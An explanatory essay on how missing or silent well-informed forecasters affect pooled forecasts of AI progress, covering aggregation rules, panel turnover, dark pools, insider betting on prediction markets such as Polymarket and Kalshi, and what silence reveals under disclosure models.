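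If the forecasters' evidence is independent, the right way to pool their forecasts is to multiply their likelihood ratios. The ten weak forecasters have a combined ratio of 1.2¹⁰ = 6.2, about the same as the strong forecaster's ratio of 6. Without the strong forecaster, the pooled odds are 6.2 to 1, or 86%. With the strong forecaster, they are 6.2 × 6 = 37 to 1, or 97%.

The strong forecaster's evidence could also have pointed the other way. Suppose it is a yes/no signal, so that a ratio of 6 means it is right six times in seven, whatever the outcome. In the table, the ten weak forecasters lean towards "yes". The table gives the forecasts when the strong forecaster's evidence also points to "yes", and the Brier score averaged over both directions the evidence could point (lower is better).

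| Rule | With the strong forecaster | Without | Average Brier score with | Average Brier score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the odds | 97% | 86% | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| Mean | 57% | 55% | 0.201 | 0.219 |
| Median | 55% | 55% | 0.219 | 0.219 |

Losing the strong forecaster hurts the pooled forecast most when the odds are multiplied, because that method makes full use of their evidence. It hurts the mean less, because their estimate has only one-eleventh of the weight. It doesn't affect the median, which would be 55% even if the strong forecaster took part and was certain. Someone who tested a median by removing the best-informed participants might therefore conclude that the pool doesn't need them, when their evidence had no effect only because of how a median is calculated.

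The choice of aggregation rule also matters more here than the strong forecaster's absence. Multiplying the odds without that forecaster scores 0.120, much better than taking the mean with them included. A pool that reports a median would gain nothing from recruiting this insider. It could improve greatly by using a better rule, if its organisers could be sure that the forecasters' evidence was independent.

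Forecasters' evidence is usually not independent. Suppose the ten weak forecasters have all read the same press release. Together they have a single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, so the right forecast is 88% with the strong forecaster and 55% without. The absence lowers the forecast by 33 percentage points, compared with 11 if all the evidence were independent, because overlap among the participants makes a missing forecaster with separate evidence matter more. Overlap between the participants and the missing forecaster makes the absence matter less. If the ten had independent evidence but the strong forecaster's included everything that five of them knew, the full pool would give 94%, and the absence would lower the forecast by 8 points. If it included what nine of them knew, the absence would lower the forecast by only 2 points.

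Most public forecasts about AI probably rely on the same benchmark scores, papers and company announcements, so the thousandth forecast adds little new information. Economic forecasters also seem to share much of their evidence. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) found that the errors of professional forecasters surveyed by the European Central Bank were strongly correlated. Shared evidence is one likely reason, though unforeseeable surprises would also make everyone wrong in the same direction.

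### What extremizing can't do

Extremizing is meant for pools whose members each hold part of the evidence. It helps recover what the participants know, but not what the missing forecasters know. The ten weak forecasters average 55%, and multiplying that average's distance from the base rate by ten, on the log-odds scale, gives the correct 86%. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar show that the right amount of extremizing falls as the forecasters' evidence overlaps more. If all ten have read the same press release, the pooled forecast should not be extremized at all.

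Getting from 55% to 97% would require multiplying the distance by almost 20, which is like adding ten invented forecasters who agree with the first ten. If the strong forecaster's evidence points to "yes", the larger multiplier gives the right answer by luck. If it points to "no", the right forecast is 51%, and the larger multiplier makes the pooled forecast much worse. The ten submitted forecasts are identical in both cases. Given what the ten know, the strong forecaster's evidence will point to "yes" about three times in four. Weighting 97% and 51% accordingly gives an average of 86%, which is the best forecast anyone can make without the strong forecaster, as long as they would have stayed silent either way.

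A more general version of the model leads to the same conclusion. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015) prove in *Partial Information Framework* that the best possible rule is the expected outcome given the submitted forecasts. They also show how to estimate each person's information and its overlap with others' when the same people answer many questions. A well-calibrated forecaster with more information gives forecasts that vary more from question to question, because good evidence lets them move further from the base rate. The covariance between two people's forecasts measures how much information they share. Rules built this way beat the usual averages on real forecasts of world events and on students' guesses of people's weights from photographs. These estimates, like accuracy weights, can't be made for people who have never submitted a forecast.

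Even when no forecaster is missing, pooling offers few guarantees unless we know how the experts' evidence overlaps. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) compares rules for pooling two experts' forecasts with an ideal forecaster who has all their evidence. If the evidence can overlap in any way, no rule has a better worst case than ignoring both experts and always forecasting 50%, which can give a Brier score 0.25 worse than the ideal forecaster's. If the experts' evidence is independent given the true state of the world, a rule based on log-odds is never more than about 0.026 worse. A typical pool does much better than these worst cases, but they show how much of the benefit of pooling depends on knowing how the experts' evidence is related.

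### When the best forecasters leave

A Metaculus employee used real forecasts from the site to compare pooled forecasts with and without the strongest forecasters. For each yes/no question, the employee ranked users by the reputation score they had before the question opened, which reflects how they had done relative to others on past questions. The employee then removed the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 users and calculated pooled forecasts for them, for the rest and for everyone. All three used the rule behind the site's main forecast at the time, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. There were 1,033 questions with at least 50 forecasters and 175 with at least 200.

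The full pool always had a better average Brier score than the pool without the best forecasters, and the gap grew as the employee removed more of them. But the best forecasters alone never clearly beat the full pool, and groups of five of them scored worse than the rest of the pool. Groups of 20 or more reliably beat the rest on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but no group of any size beat the rest on average on questions with more than 200.

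Part of the damage may come from having fewer forecasters. When the employee instead removed the forecasters with the worst reputations, the pool also became slightly less accurate. It was still usually more accurate than the pool without the best forecasters, so the forecasters' quality seems to matter as well as their number. All these differences were small, as we would expect of a median from the eleven-forecaster example. Another of the site's pooled forecasts, which gives more weight to accurate users and extremizes the result, beat the other methods in most comparisons.

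The comparison has a few weaknesses. Reputation may not measure skill well, especially among low-reputation users, many of whom are just new. Small groups update less often than large ones, so a pool of five experts may be less accurate than a crowd because its forecasts are out of date. Only 27 questions had 600 or more forecasters, so the results for the largest crowds are uncertain.

The best forecasters on Metaculus have good records across many questions. They tend to be better at using public evidence, so their evidence overlaps heavily with everyone else's. The results suggest that a large public pool that uses a median can lose a few dozen skilled generalists without much harm, but they aren't evidence about the effect of losing the one participant who had seen an unreleased model's score.

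### False trends

The median forecast date for an AI milestone can move because different people answered, as well as because experts changed their views. Many readers care more about a forecast's direction than its level, and they take a move from 2035 to 2033 to mean that experts have become more confident of fast progress.

*Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) uses an example with four forecasters to show how a missing reply can change the mean forecast. Two expect inflation of 4% and two expect 2%, so the mean is 3%. In the next survey nobody has changed their mind, but one of the forecasters expecting 2% does not reply. The mean rises to 3.3%, as if inflation fears were growing. If one of those expecting 4% had dropped out instead, the mean would have fallen to 2.7%.

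A panel's forecast of AI progress could easily shift because members stop answering, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a panel has ten members, five of whom expect a milestone in 2030 and five in 2040. Two of those who expect 2030 take jobs at an AI company and stop answering because of confidentiality rules. The mean forecast that outsiders see moves from 2035 to about 2036. By then, the two who left may have seen results that would make them say 2028.

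Engelberg and colleagues found that the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists, had an average of 34 participants per round between 1992 and 2006. About nine of them were absent a year later, and about ten others had taken their place. In early 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which runs the survey, reported that forecasters expected growth of 0.7% in the current quarter, down from 2.2% three months earlier. It cited 50 forecasters, but only 42 had taken part in both rounds. The economic outlook was getting worse at the time, so much of the fall was probably real, but the published figures did not show how much was due to the change in participants.

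Turnover matters in this survey because the differences between forecasters persisted. Forecasters' inflation estimates had a correlation of 0.48 with their own estimates a year earlier, and people who were unusually uncertain in one round tended to stay that way for years. Replacing a forecaster therefore tends to change the panel's mix of outlooks. Many AI forecasters also seem to have a settled outlook, which would make AI panels vulnerable to the same problem.

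Turnover can also distort how uncertain a group appears to be. In the European survey, Johnson and colleagues found that more than half of the forecasters did not take part regularly. When a forecaster with an unusual view drops out, the spread of the combined forecast narrows, even though the future is no more predictable. Participation was especially unstable in periods of economic stress, when readers most need to know how uncertain the outlook is. Forecasters who took part more often also tended to be more accurate, so participation was not random. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, found that entry and exit can greatly affect how well the usual pooling methods perform in real time.

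However, newcomers and leavers are not always very different from regular participants. *Do Survey Joiners and Leavers Differ from Regular Participants?* (Clements, 2021) examined the US survey from 1991 to 2014, when an average of 1.4 people joined and 1.4 left each quarter, out of about 39. Both groups gave less accurate probability forecasts of inflation than regular participants, but were about as good at forecasting economic growth. After Clements allowed for lasting differences between individuals, the leavers' inflation forecasts were no longer clearly worse. But a newcomer can be as accurate as the person they replace and still be more optimistic, which is enough to create a false trend.

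The simplest way to keep turnover in a panel from distorting a trend is to compare the same people over time. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with the experts on its AI panel who answered both the first and eighth surveys, and found that the share who thought AI would most likely turn out to be "the technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. The comparison leaves out anyone who stopped answering in between, including any expert who joined an AI company and saw something that changed their mind.

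## Choosing between public and private venues

Someone with a well-informed estimate about AI can publish it, trade on it or keep it inside a company. Economists have studied a similar choice in the stock market, where investors can use a public exchange or a dark pool, a private trading venue whose orders nobody else can see. *Do Dark Pools Harm Price Discovery?* (Zhu, 2014) showed that a dark pool can make the public price more informative, although regulators had worried that dark pools would make public prices less informative. If the same were true of forecasting, private venues would harm public forecasts less than one might expect.

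### How a dark pool can improve the public price

In Zhu's model, a share will soon turn out to be worth one of two amounts, say $110 or $90, with equal probability. Informed traders have found out which. Uninformed traders buy or sell for other reasons, such as needing cash.

On the exchange, a dealer is always willing to trade, selling for a little more than $100 and buying for a little less. This markup has to cover what the dealer loses to informed traders. Suppose 30 informed and 60 uninformed traders each want to trade one share. If the markup is S dollars, the dealer loses 10 − S to each informed trader and gains S on average from each uninformed one. The dealer therefore breaks even when

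S = 10 × informed orders / all orders

which is 10 × 30/90, or $3.33.

The dark pool matches buyers with sellers at $100 without a dealer, and if there are too many buyers, it chooses among them at random. Suppose half of the uninformed traders move there, 15 to buy and 15 to sell. If the share is worth $110, every informed trader wants to buy. When 10 of them join the pool, 25 buyers compete for 15 shares and each has a 60% chance of getting one, so an informed trader in the pool expects to make 0.6 × $10 = $6. The other 20 informed traders stay on the exchange, where the markup is now 10 × 20/50 = $4 and the profit is also $6, so nobody gains by switching. If all 30 had gone to the pool, each would have had a one in three chance of trading and an expected profit of only $3.33.

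Uninformed traders find it easier to trade in the pool because some want to buy and others want to sell. An uninformed buyer has a 60% chance of getting a share if it is worth $110 and is certain to get one if it is worth $90, because the informed traders are then selling, so the average chance is 80%. Getting the $90 shares more often costs this buyer $2 on average, less than the $4 markup on the exchange. Only people who would lose a lot by waiting prefer the exchange.

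| | Exchange only | Exchange and dark pool |
|---|---|---|
| Informed orders on the exchange | 30 | 20 |
| Uninformed orders on the exchange | 60 | 30 |
| Informed share of exchange orders | 33% | 40% |
| Dealer's markup | $3.33 | $4.00 |
| Informed trader's expected profit | $6.67 | $6.00 |

In the example, the exchange loses half of its uninformed orders but only a third of its informed ones. Zhu told MIT News that the dark pool is "like a screening device that siphons off uninformed traders". Zhu measures how much people can learn from trading on the exchange by dividing the number of informed orders by the typical imbalance between uninformed buying and selling. Here the informed orders fall by a third and the imbalance by half, so the ratio rises by a third. In one of Zhu's own numerical examples, where the information is very valuable, adding a dark pool reduces the typical error in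 the exchange's closing price from 7.1% to 2.6% of the amount at stake.

### When the result fails

A dark pool can improve the public price only if uninformed traders are free to move to it. If they must stay on the exchange, the dark pool can only draw informed traders away, which makes the public price worse. Zhu constructs an example in which this happens, and an earlier model that let only the informed trader choose a venue also found that dark pools do harm.

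The improvement also depends on uninformed orders rising and falling together, as when bad economic news makes many people sell at once. If each person traded independently, halving their number would reduce the typical imbalance by only about 30%. Informed orders fall by 33% in the example, so people would learn slightly less from the exchange than before.

Zhu assumes many small informed traders, none of whom can move the price alone. Ye and Zhu (Wei Zhu, a different economist) instead study one large informed trader in *Strategic Informed Trading and Dark Pools* (2018). They find that this trader uses the dark pool more when the information is more valuable, which makes the public price less informative. Trades by activist investors, who buy stakes in companies to press for changes, support their predictions. A hedge fund with billions of dollars in AI shares is more like Ye and Zhu's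 large trader than one of the 30 small traders.

The benefit is also smaller when information stays private for longer. An engineer's knowledge of a test result may be useful for only a few weeks, but a fund's theory about AI in the 2030s could stay valuable for years.

Evidence from real stock markets is mixed. Most of the studies Zhu reviews link more dark trading to wider markups on exchanges, as the model predicts, but others find narrower markups or more efficient prices. In addition, wide markups are only indirect evidence that a price contains more information.

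### Platforms that pay nothing

In Zhu's model, informed traders stay on the exchange because they can make money there. Metaculus doesn't pay for forecasts. If it replaced the exchange in the example, an informed trader would earn nothing, rather than $6, by going public, and would prefer the dark pool even with a tiny chance of trading there. Crowding in the dark pool would no longer give informed traders a reason to return to the public venue. People with no valuable information to sell would still forecast for fun, so the public venue would tend to lose mainly its informed forecasters, the reverse of Zhu's result.

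Private venues also differ in whom they admit. Brattle's *Informed Trading in Dark Venues* reports that the economist Nguyet Nguyen found informed trading in a dark venue open to everyone but not in those that restricted access. AI companies and investment funds also restrict access, but with the opposite effect, because they hire people for what they know.

An investor can trade on an estimate in the morning and still post it on Metaculus in the afternoon, so an unpaid platform may receive some informed forecasts after a delay instead of not at all. The investor's trades can also move a public price, but it will usually be a share price. Nobody can work out the chance that a model will pass a particular test from a chipmaker's share price, which also depends on interest rates and export rules. Many employees of AI companies aren't allowed to trade on what they know, so whether they forecast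 in public depends on motives for secrecy other than profit, such as fear of punishment.

*Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports that play-money markets forecast sports about as well as real-money markets, but that real money improved accuracy for other kinds of events. One explanation is that most of the evidence about a football match is public, so a site depends less on people with private information to sell than on people who enjoy analysing public evidence. Manifold's play-money markets are well calibrated and about as accurate as traditional prediction markets, but their prices can stay wrong for a long time if nobody is willing to correct them. When researchers placed random trades on Manifold, the effect on prices lasted for weeks and was larger in markets with fewer traders.

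Real-money prediction markets are the public venues most like Zhu's exchange. Survey organisers rarely know which participants are well informed, but *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) argues that a market's operator doesn't need to know, because informed traders move the price through their own bets.

But these markets are small. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) puts the value of all outstanding contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi, its main US rival, at less than $500 million. The profit from a contract like Polymarket's on FrontierMath would matter little to a fund managing billions, though it might tempt an engineer.

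### Bets on AI companies

In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report at length. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so we can't tell whether they concerned model capabilities, product release dates or something else.

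WIRED also asked whether there had been others. Polymarket records every trade on a public ledger, which identifies each account, or wallet, by a code instead of a name. The financial data platform Unusual Whales searched the ledger for suspicious bets on OpenAI made since March 2023, using factors such as account age, trading history and bet size. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, including bets on when OpenAI would release products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, and on whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never bet from it again.

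The largest cluster came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, when 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Matt Saincome, the head of Unusual Whales, said this raised "a real question about whether the secret is getting out".

Someone at OpenAI may well have been behind some of these bets, but the ledger can't prove it because it doesn't show who owns a wallet, where they got their information or whether they had promised to keep it secret. All 13 wallets could belong to one person, or one could belong to an insider and the other 12 to people who noticed the insider's bet and copied it. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) points out that speculators can quickly observe insider bets and act on them. Some traders may also have guessed the launch date from public clues.

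Winning often is also weak evidence. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir (2026) searched two years of Polymarket trading and flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs. They reported in March that flagged traders won 69.9% of the time, far more often than chance would predict, and made about $143 million, which they called "almost certainly a lower bound".

A revised version in August, which Macey and Enriques describe, is more cautious. It compares how often the flagged traders won with how often the prices they paid implied they would. Someone who buys contracts at 74 cents should win about 74% of the time without any special knowledge. The flagged traders won 75.03% of the time, only slightly more than the 74.35% their prices implied. The most suspicious bets earned $171.8 million more than their prices implied, while the less suspicious ones earned $52.8 million less. But profitability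 was one of the five signals that Mitts and Ofir used to decide which bets were suspicious, so some of this difference is built into the method. The revised version no longer presents their profit figure as a lower bound on profits from insider trading.

Stricter criteria produce much smaller numbers. Macey and Enriques report that Gómez-Cram and colleagues found 967 likely insiders among about 1.72 million Polymarket accounts by looking for implausibly good records, suspicious timing and indifference to price. The 967 accounts made up 0.2% of trading volume and appeared in 6% of markets. This method will miss people who know one secret and place one modest bet, as an AI company's employee might.

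### The Google case

In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, a press release from the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. These are allegations, and he did not enter a plea at his first court appearance.

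Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* reports that the bets were about Google's Year in Search, an annual list of popular searches. One was that the singer d4vd would be the most-searched person of 2025. Although Google is a leading AI developer, the case had nothing to do with AI capability. Google said the engineer found the information with a tool available to all employees. If so, thousands of people could have placed the same bets.

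Neither the Google case nor the flagged OpenAI bets is evidence that insiders are improving public forecasts of AI capabilities. The known bets were on search rankings, release dates and one executive's job. These topics suit an inside trader because the answer is already settled or nearly so, and the market pays out soon. An unreleased model's benchmark score is just as suitable if the market closes within weeks. Questions about AI in 2035 lack this appeal because the trader's money would be tied up for years.

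### Whether insiders improve the price

Robin Hanson, an economist who helped develop prediction markets, wants insiders to take part. "You want them trading," he told Fortune, because the purpose of a market is to inform decisions (Hong, 2026, *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading*). Macey and Enriques largely agree. They see less reason to keep informed people out of prediction markets than out of stock markets, because share prices help direct investment, while a prediction market produces little of value besides its forecast. In their example, the price of the contract on the winner of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize rose from about 2 cents to 70 in the hours before the announcement, giving everyone else an early and accurate forecast.

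Other trades have been profitable without informing anyone. Just before US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, one account bet about $38,500 that he would lose power, at an average price of 7.4 cents, and made about $485,000. The bets had no noticeable effect on the price. Mitts and Ofir describe six new wallets that made about $1.2 million between them from bets placed before the US and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. One of them began buying 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price still implied only a 17% chance of an attack.

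Most of the accuracy of prediction markets seems to come from a few skilled traders rather than from insiders. Gómez-Cram and colleagues attribute it to about 3% of Polymarket accounts, whose owners analyse public information unusually well and trade in 78 different markets on average. Stephanie reports in *Polymarket’s “smart money” is just 3% of users, study finds* that suspected insiders moved prices faster than others did, but only in isolated markets. AI may be an important exception, because hundreds of employees can know a launch date that even the best outside analyst can only guess.

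The objection to letting insiders trade is that they drive other people away. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a model passes a test, and outsiders think the chance is 50%. Under Zhu's formula, if one order in ten comes from someone who knows the answer, a dealer has to sell at 55 cents and buy at 45 to break even. An analyst who has studied the public evidence and believes the chance is 60% can buy at 55 and expect a profit. But if four orders in ten come from people who know, the dealer has to sell at 70 cents and buy at 30. The analyst can't expect to profit at either price, so they don't trade, and their estimate never affects the price. Polymarket has traders who post offers instead of a single dealer, but they face the same risk of trading with someone who knows more.

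Casual bettors may leave as well. Macey and Enriques regard this mainly as a loss of entertainment, and expect platforms to deal with it because platforms earn fees from trading. But they also say that casual bettors' losses fund the work of the skilled traders who make prices accurate. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* likewise notes that informed trading is less profitable without uninformed traders, so people gather less information.

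Which effect is larger probably depends on when someone needs the forecast. An insider can move a price from 17% to near certainty shortly before an announcement, which helps people who need to know that day. A company planning six months ahead relies on skilled outsiders, and gets a worse forecast if they have stopped trading for fear of losing to insiders at the end. Inside trading would help that company only if someone already had the answer that early, as when an AI developer has an impressive test result that it won't publish for months.

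### What bans do to price information

Polymarket once welcomed informed traders, and its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, praised the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market" (quoted in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*). In early 2026, both Polymarket and Kalshi changed their rules to stop employees from trading contracts tied to their employers. Kalshi checks its users' identities and searches social media and employment records for connections to the events they bet on. It opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and more than that in the first quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026).

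Employers also ban betting on inside information. OpenAI forbids employees from using its confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets, and Google called its engineer's alleged bets a serious breach of its rules.

In the US, Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates prediction markets, forbids people to trade on important non-public information only if doing so breaches a duty of trust or confidence. An OpenAI engineer who bets on an unreleased model's score would probably break the rule, but an independent researcher who spends $50,000 testing public models, keeps the results private and bets on them would not. Macey and Enriques warn that a general ban on trading with non-public information would also stop people like this researcher, so markets would lose evidence that was obtained legitimately.

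Even a narrow ban makes prices less informative when only insiders know the answer. It deters honest and cautious employees most. Those who ignore it have a reason to make small bets from several accounts, which move the price less. They may also choose the venue with the weakest enforcement. In March, Mitts and Ofir argued that informed traders faced fewer legal constraints on Polymarket, whose legal status was unsettled, than on Kalshi.

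If outsiders trust the ban, though, they can trade at smaller markups and have more reason to research questions whose answers nobody knows yet. A ban therefore hurts forecasts most in the last days before a launch or a benchmark result, and may improve forecasts made long before. Someone reading a price on a well-policed market should assume it reflects little of what AI companies' employees know.

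### Markets inside companies

A company can let its employees bet without telling the public anything. Several have run internal prediction markets on matters such as sales and project deadlines. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied those at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015). The markets' forecasts had a mean squared error as much as 25% lower than those of the companies' own experts. A 25% reduction in mean squared error makes a typical error about 13% smaller. The gain is modest, but the markets had few traders and weak incentives, and the experts they beat were also company employees.

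At Google, prices in the employees' prediction market were too optimistic about outcomes that would be good for the company. The bias shrank over time, partly because experienced traders bet against it. Prices in an AI company's internal market might likewise be too optimistic about its next model, at least at first, even if many of the traders had worked on that model.

Traders in a small internal market also need someone to trade with. In an order book, a bet goes through only if another trader accepts it, but an automated market maker is a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of the bet. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared the two in a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, and the automated market maker produced more accurate forecasts. An automated market maker would probably help most in a company where only a few dozen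 people know enough about a project to bet on it.

An internal market on AI capability could combine the knowledge of engineers on different teams, including those who would never answer an outside survey. But its price would have to stay as confidential as the test results behind it, because a sudden jump would reveal those results.

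## What can be inferred from silence

When a well-informed person declines to give a forecast, others may still guess roughly what it would have been. Job applicants with high grades usually mention them, so an employer who sees no grades on a CV has reason to suspect they are low. Economists have worked out when this kind of inference holds and tested it on stock analysts, who often stop covering a company rather than criticise it.

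### Why silence can mean the worst

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives an example in which students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, the others average 2.9, and employers will assume 2.9 for anyone who stays silent. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then do better by revealing theirs. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, so those between 2.45 and 2.9 reveal theirs too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only students with a 2.0 have nothing to gain from revealing their grades. It can't stop earlier, because the best student in a silent group is always above the group's average unless they all have the same grades.

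In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers a salesman who knows more about a product than the buyer does. The salesman can leave facts out but can't misstate them, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. The buyer assumes that anything missing is as bad as it could be, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. Sanford Grossman made the argument in 1980, and Milgrom proved this version of it. The result requires that revealing facts costs nothing and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back.

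Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to hear only a few facts. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those. An AI company is in much the same position when it launches a model with a chart of ten benchmark results but could have shown thirty. If the benchmarks are comparable, readers should assume that the model does no better against its rivals on the other twenty than on the weakest of the ten.

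Unraveling stops early if speaking has a cost. Suppose people's estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, everyone wants others to believe that theirs is high, and speaking costs c. In Smith's version of the model, people speak if their estimate is above a threshold T, where

T − c = T/2

so T = 2c. At a cost of 0.1, people below 0.2 keep quiet, and their average is 0.1. Someone at 0.15 could raise other people's opinion from 0.1 to 0.15 by speaking, but the gain of 0.05 is less than the cost. If the cost is 0.5 or more, nobody speaks and silence reveals nothing. An engineer who would lose their job for publishing a forecast probably faces a cost that high.

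### When the person may know nothing

In Milgrom's model, the buyer knows that the salesman has the facts. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in a 1985 model, which Jung and Kwon developed further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). Investors in their model can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

In a simple case, the evidence on some question supports an estimate that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A person has seen the evidence with probability q. Someone who has seen it can prove what it shows, but someone who hasn't can't prove their ignorance. Everyone wants other people's estimates to be high, so an informed person speaks only if the evidence supports an estimate above some threshold t.

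The silent people are then a mixture. A share 1 − q of all people are uninformed, and the evidence they haven't seen supports 1/2 on average. A share qt are informed but have evidence below the threshold, which averages t/2. The right estimate after silence is the average of the two groups, weighted by size:

[(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / (1 − q + qt)

Someone whose evidence supports exactly t must do equally well by speaking or staying silent, so this average must equal t. Rearranging gives

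qt²/2 + (1 − q)t − (1 − q)/2 = 0

The value t is both the threshold for speaking and the right estimate after silence. It is 0.41 when q is 0.5 and 0.24 when q is 0.9.

| Chance that the person is informed | Right estimate after silence | Share of silent people who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

Silence is strong evidence only when it comes from someone who almost certainly knows something. If a machine-learning researcher has a 10% chance of having seen a decisive result, their absence from a forecasting platform should lower the estimate by only about 0.01. Even a 1% chance that the silent person is uninformed keeps the estimate well above zero. This inference penalizes people who are silent because they know nothing. If others think such a person is 90% likely to know something, their estimate after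 the silence is 0.24, when it would be 0.5 if the person could prove their ignorance.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* applies the same idea to witnesses, since a court may doubt both the facts and whether the witness knows them. Sometimes people learn later that information was withheld. Jung and Kwon note that if bad news about a company comes out independently and its managers then produce figures showing that things are less bad, investors can conclude that the managers had been withholding those figures.

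The chance that someone is informed also tends to grow with time. The economist Peter DeMarzo explains that the longer a company goes without reporting good news, the more wary investors become (*Peter DeMarzo*, Stanford Graduate School of Business). An AI company may not have tested a new model on a particular benchmark within a week of finishing it, but it is much less believable that it still hasn't after six months.

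### When people want others' estimates to be low

The inference reverses for someone who benefits when other people's estimates are low, because they reveal low estimates and hide high ones. Their threshold is 1 − t. At q = 0.5 they speak if the evidence supports an estimate below 0.59, and at q = 0.9 if it supports one below 0.76. If they stay silent, the right estimate equals the threshold. A fund that is still buying AI shares would prefer other investors to expect slow progress, so its silence is a reason to raise one's forecast, while silence from a start-up seeking investment is a reason to lower it.

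Stock analysts sometimes leave good news out of their earnings forecasts for the current quarter because company managers, who like to announce earnings above the forecasts, persuade them to. According to WashU, Kaplan and Ham studied 8,860 analysts and 7,933 companies over 71 quarters. Analysts were 50% more likely to revise their current earnings forecasts down than up (19.5% against 13%), but 20% more likely to raise their share-price targets and forecasts of later earnings than to lower them (11.2% against 9.3%). The companies most likely to meet or beat the earnings forecasts were those whose price targets had gone up, so analysts seem to have put some of the good news in the price targets.

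If nobody knows whether a silent person wants others' estimates to be high or low, silence may reveal nothing about that person's own estimate. Suppose that 90% of people are informed, and that half of them want others' estimates to be high and half want them to be low. Then 55% of people stay silent, and more than four fifths of those are hiding an estimate, but the hidden high and low estimates balance, so the right estimate after silence is still 0.5. If three quarters of people want others' estimates to be high, it is 0.39, which is much closer to 0.5 than the 0.24 when everyone does.

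A single company can also have mixed motives. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which very good news might provoke someone else to act against the company, so in some cases the company reveals only moderate news. An AI developer may want investors to believe that its next model is strong, but not so strong that regulators delay the release. Its silence could mean that the results are disappointing or alarmingly good.

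### What analysts' silence has revealed

Analysts at brokerages publish earnings forecasts and rate shares from "Strong Buy" to "Strong Sell". They have reasons to avoid publishing bad news. It can annoy the managers who give them information and might hire the brokerage for investment banking, and a "sell" recommendation mainly interests people who already own the shares.

McNichols and O'Brien's *Self-selection and analyst coverage* (1997) found that stock analysts tend to start covering companies when they have good news about them and drop companies when they have bad news. The sample had 523 analysts at 129 brokerages and 3,774 companies, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Trouble with Good News* (1997). Analysts were also slower to deliver bad news. The median time between downgrades was 127 days, compared with 98 between upgrades, perhaps because analysts waited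 to see whether things would improve.

Sun and Liu (2010), in *Analysts’ decision on initiating or discontinuing coverage and future firm performance*, used the same data, which cover July 1987 to December 1994. They measured each company's return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' investment) in the first financial year to end after the analyst's decision. The median company that an analyst dropped was 3.2 percentage points above its industry's median, compared with 5.1 points for companies that analysts kept. Newly added companies were 6.0 points above it, compared with about 4.4 points for a similar group of companies with continuing coverage.

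An investor who noticed that an analyst had stopped covering a company learned some bad news that the final rating did not show. Only 11% of the dropped companies had a final rating of "Sell" or "Strong Sell", while half had a "Hold". Among companies with a "Hold", later profitability was 2.5 points above the industry median for the dropped ones and 4.4 points above it for the others. Because the typical dropped company was still more profitable than most of its industry, the investor should have inferred mediocre news rather than the worst. The effect on share prices was small. Over the following six months, the median dropped share trailed shares in companies of similar size by 1.7%, compared with 0.7% for shares that analysts kept.

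Scherbina (2008), in *Suppressed Negative Information and Future Underperformance*, estimated how much bad news was hidden about companies that other analysts still covered. Her measure was the proportion of a company's analysts who had stopped revising their annual earnings forecasts. The higher the proportion, the more likely the company was to announce disappointing earnings and the worse its shares did around the announcement. Institutional investors tended to sell beforehand, but prices adjusted slowly enough for traders to profit from the pattern.

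Unraveling depends on an audience that suspects the worst of silence, and Scherbina's results suggest that many investors don't. A trusting audience makes silence more attractive. In the model with q = 0.9, if the audience assumed 0.5 for anyone who said nothing, every informed person below 0.5 would stay silent. The right estimate after silence would then be 0.30, so the audience's estimate of 0.5 would be 0.20 too high.

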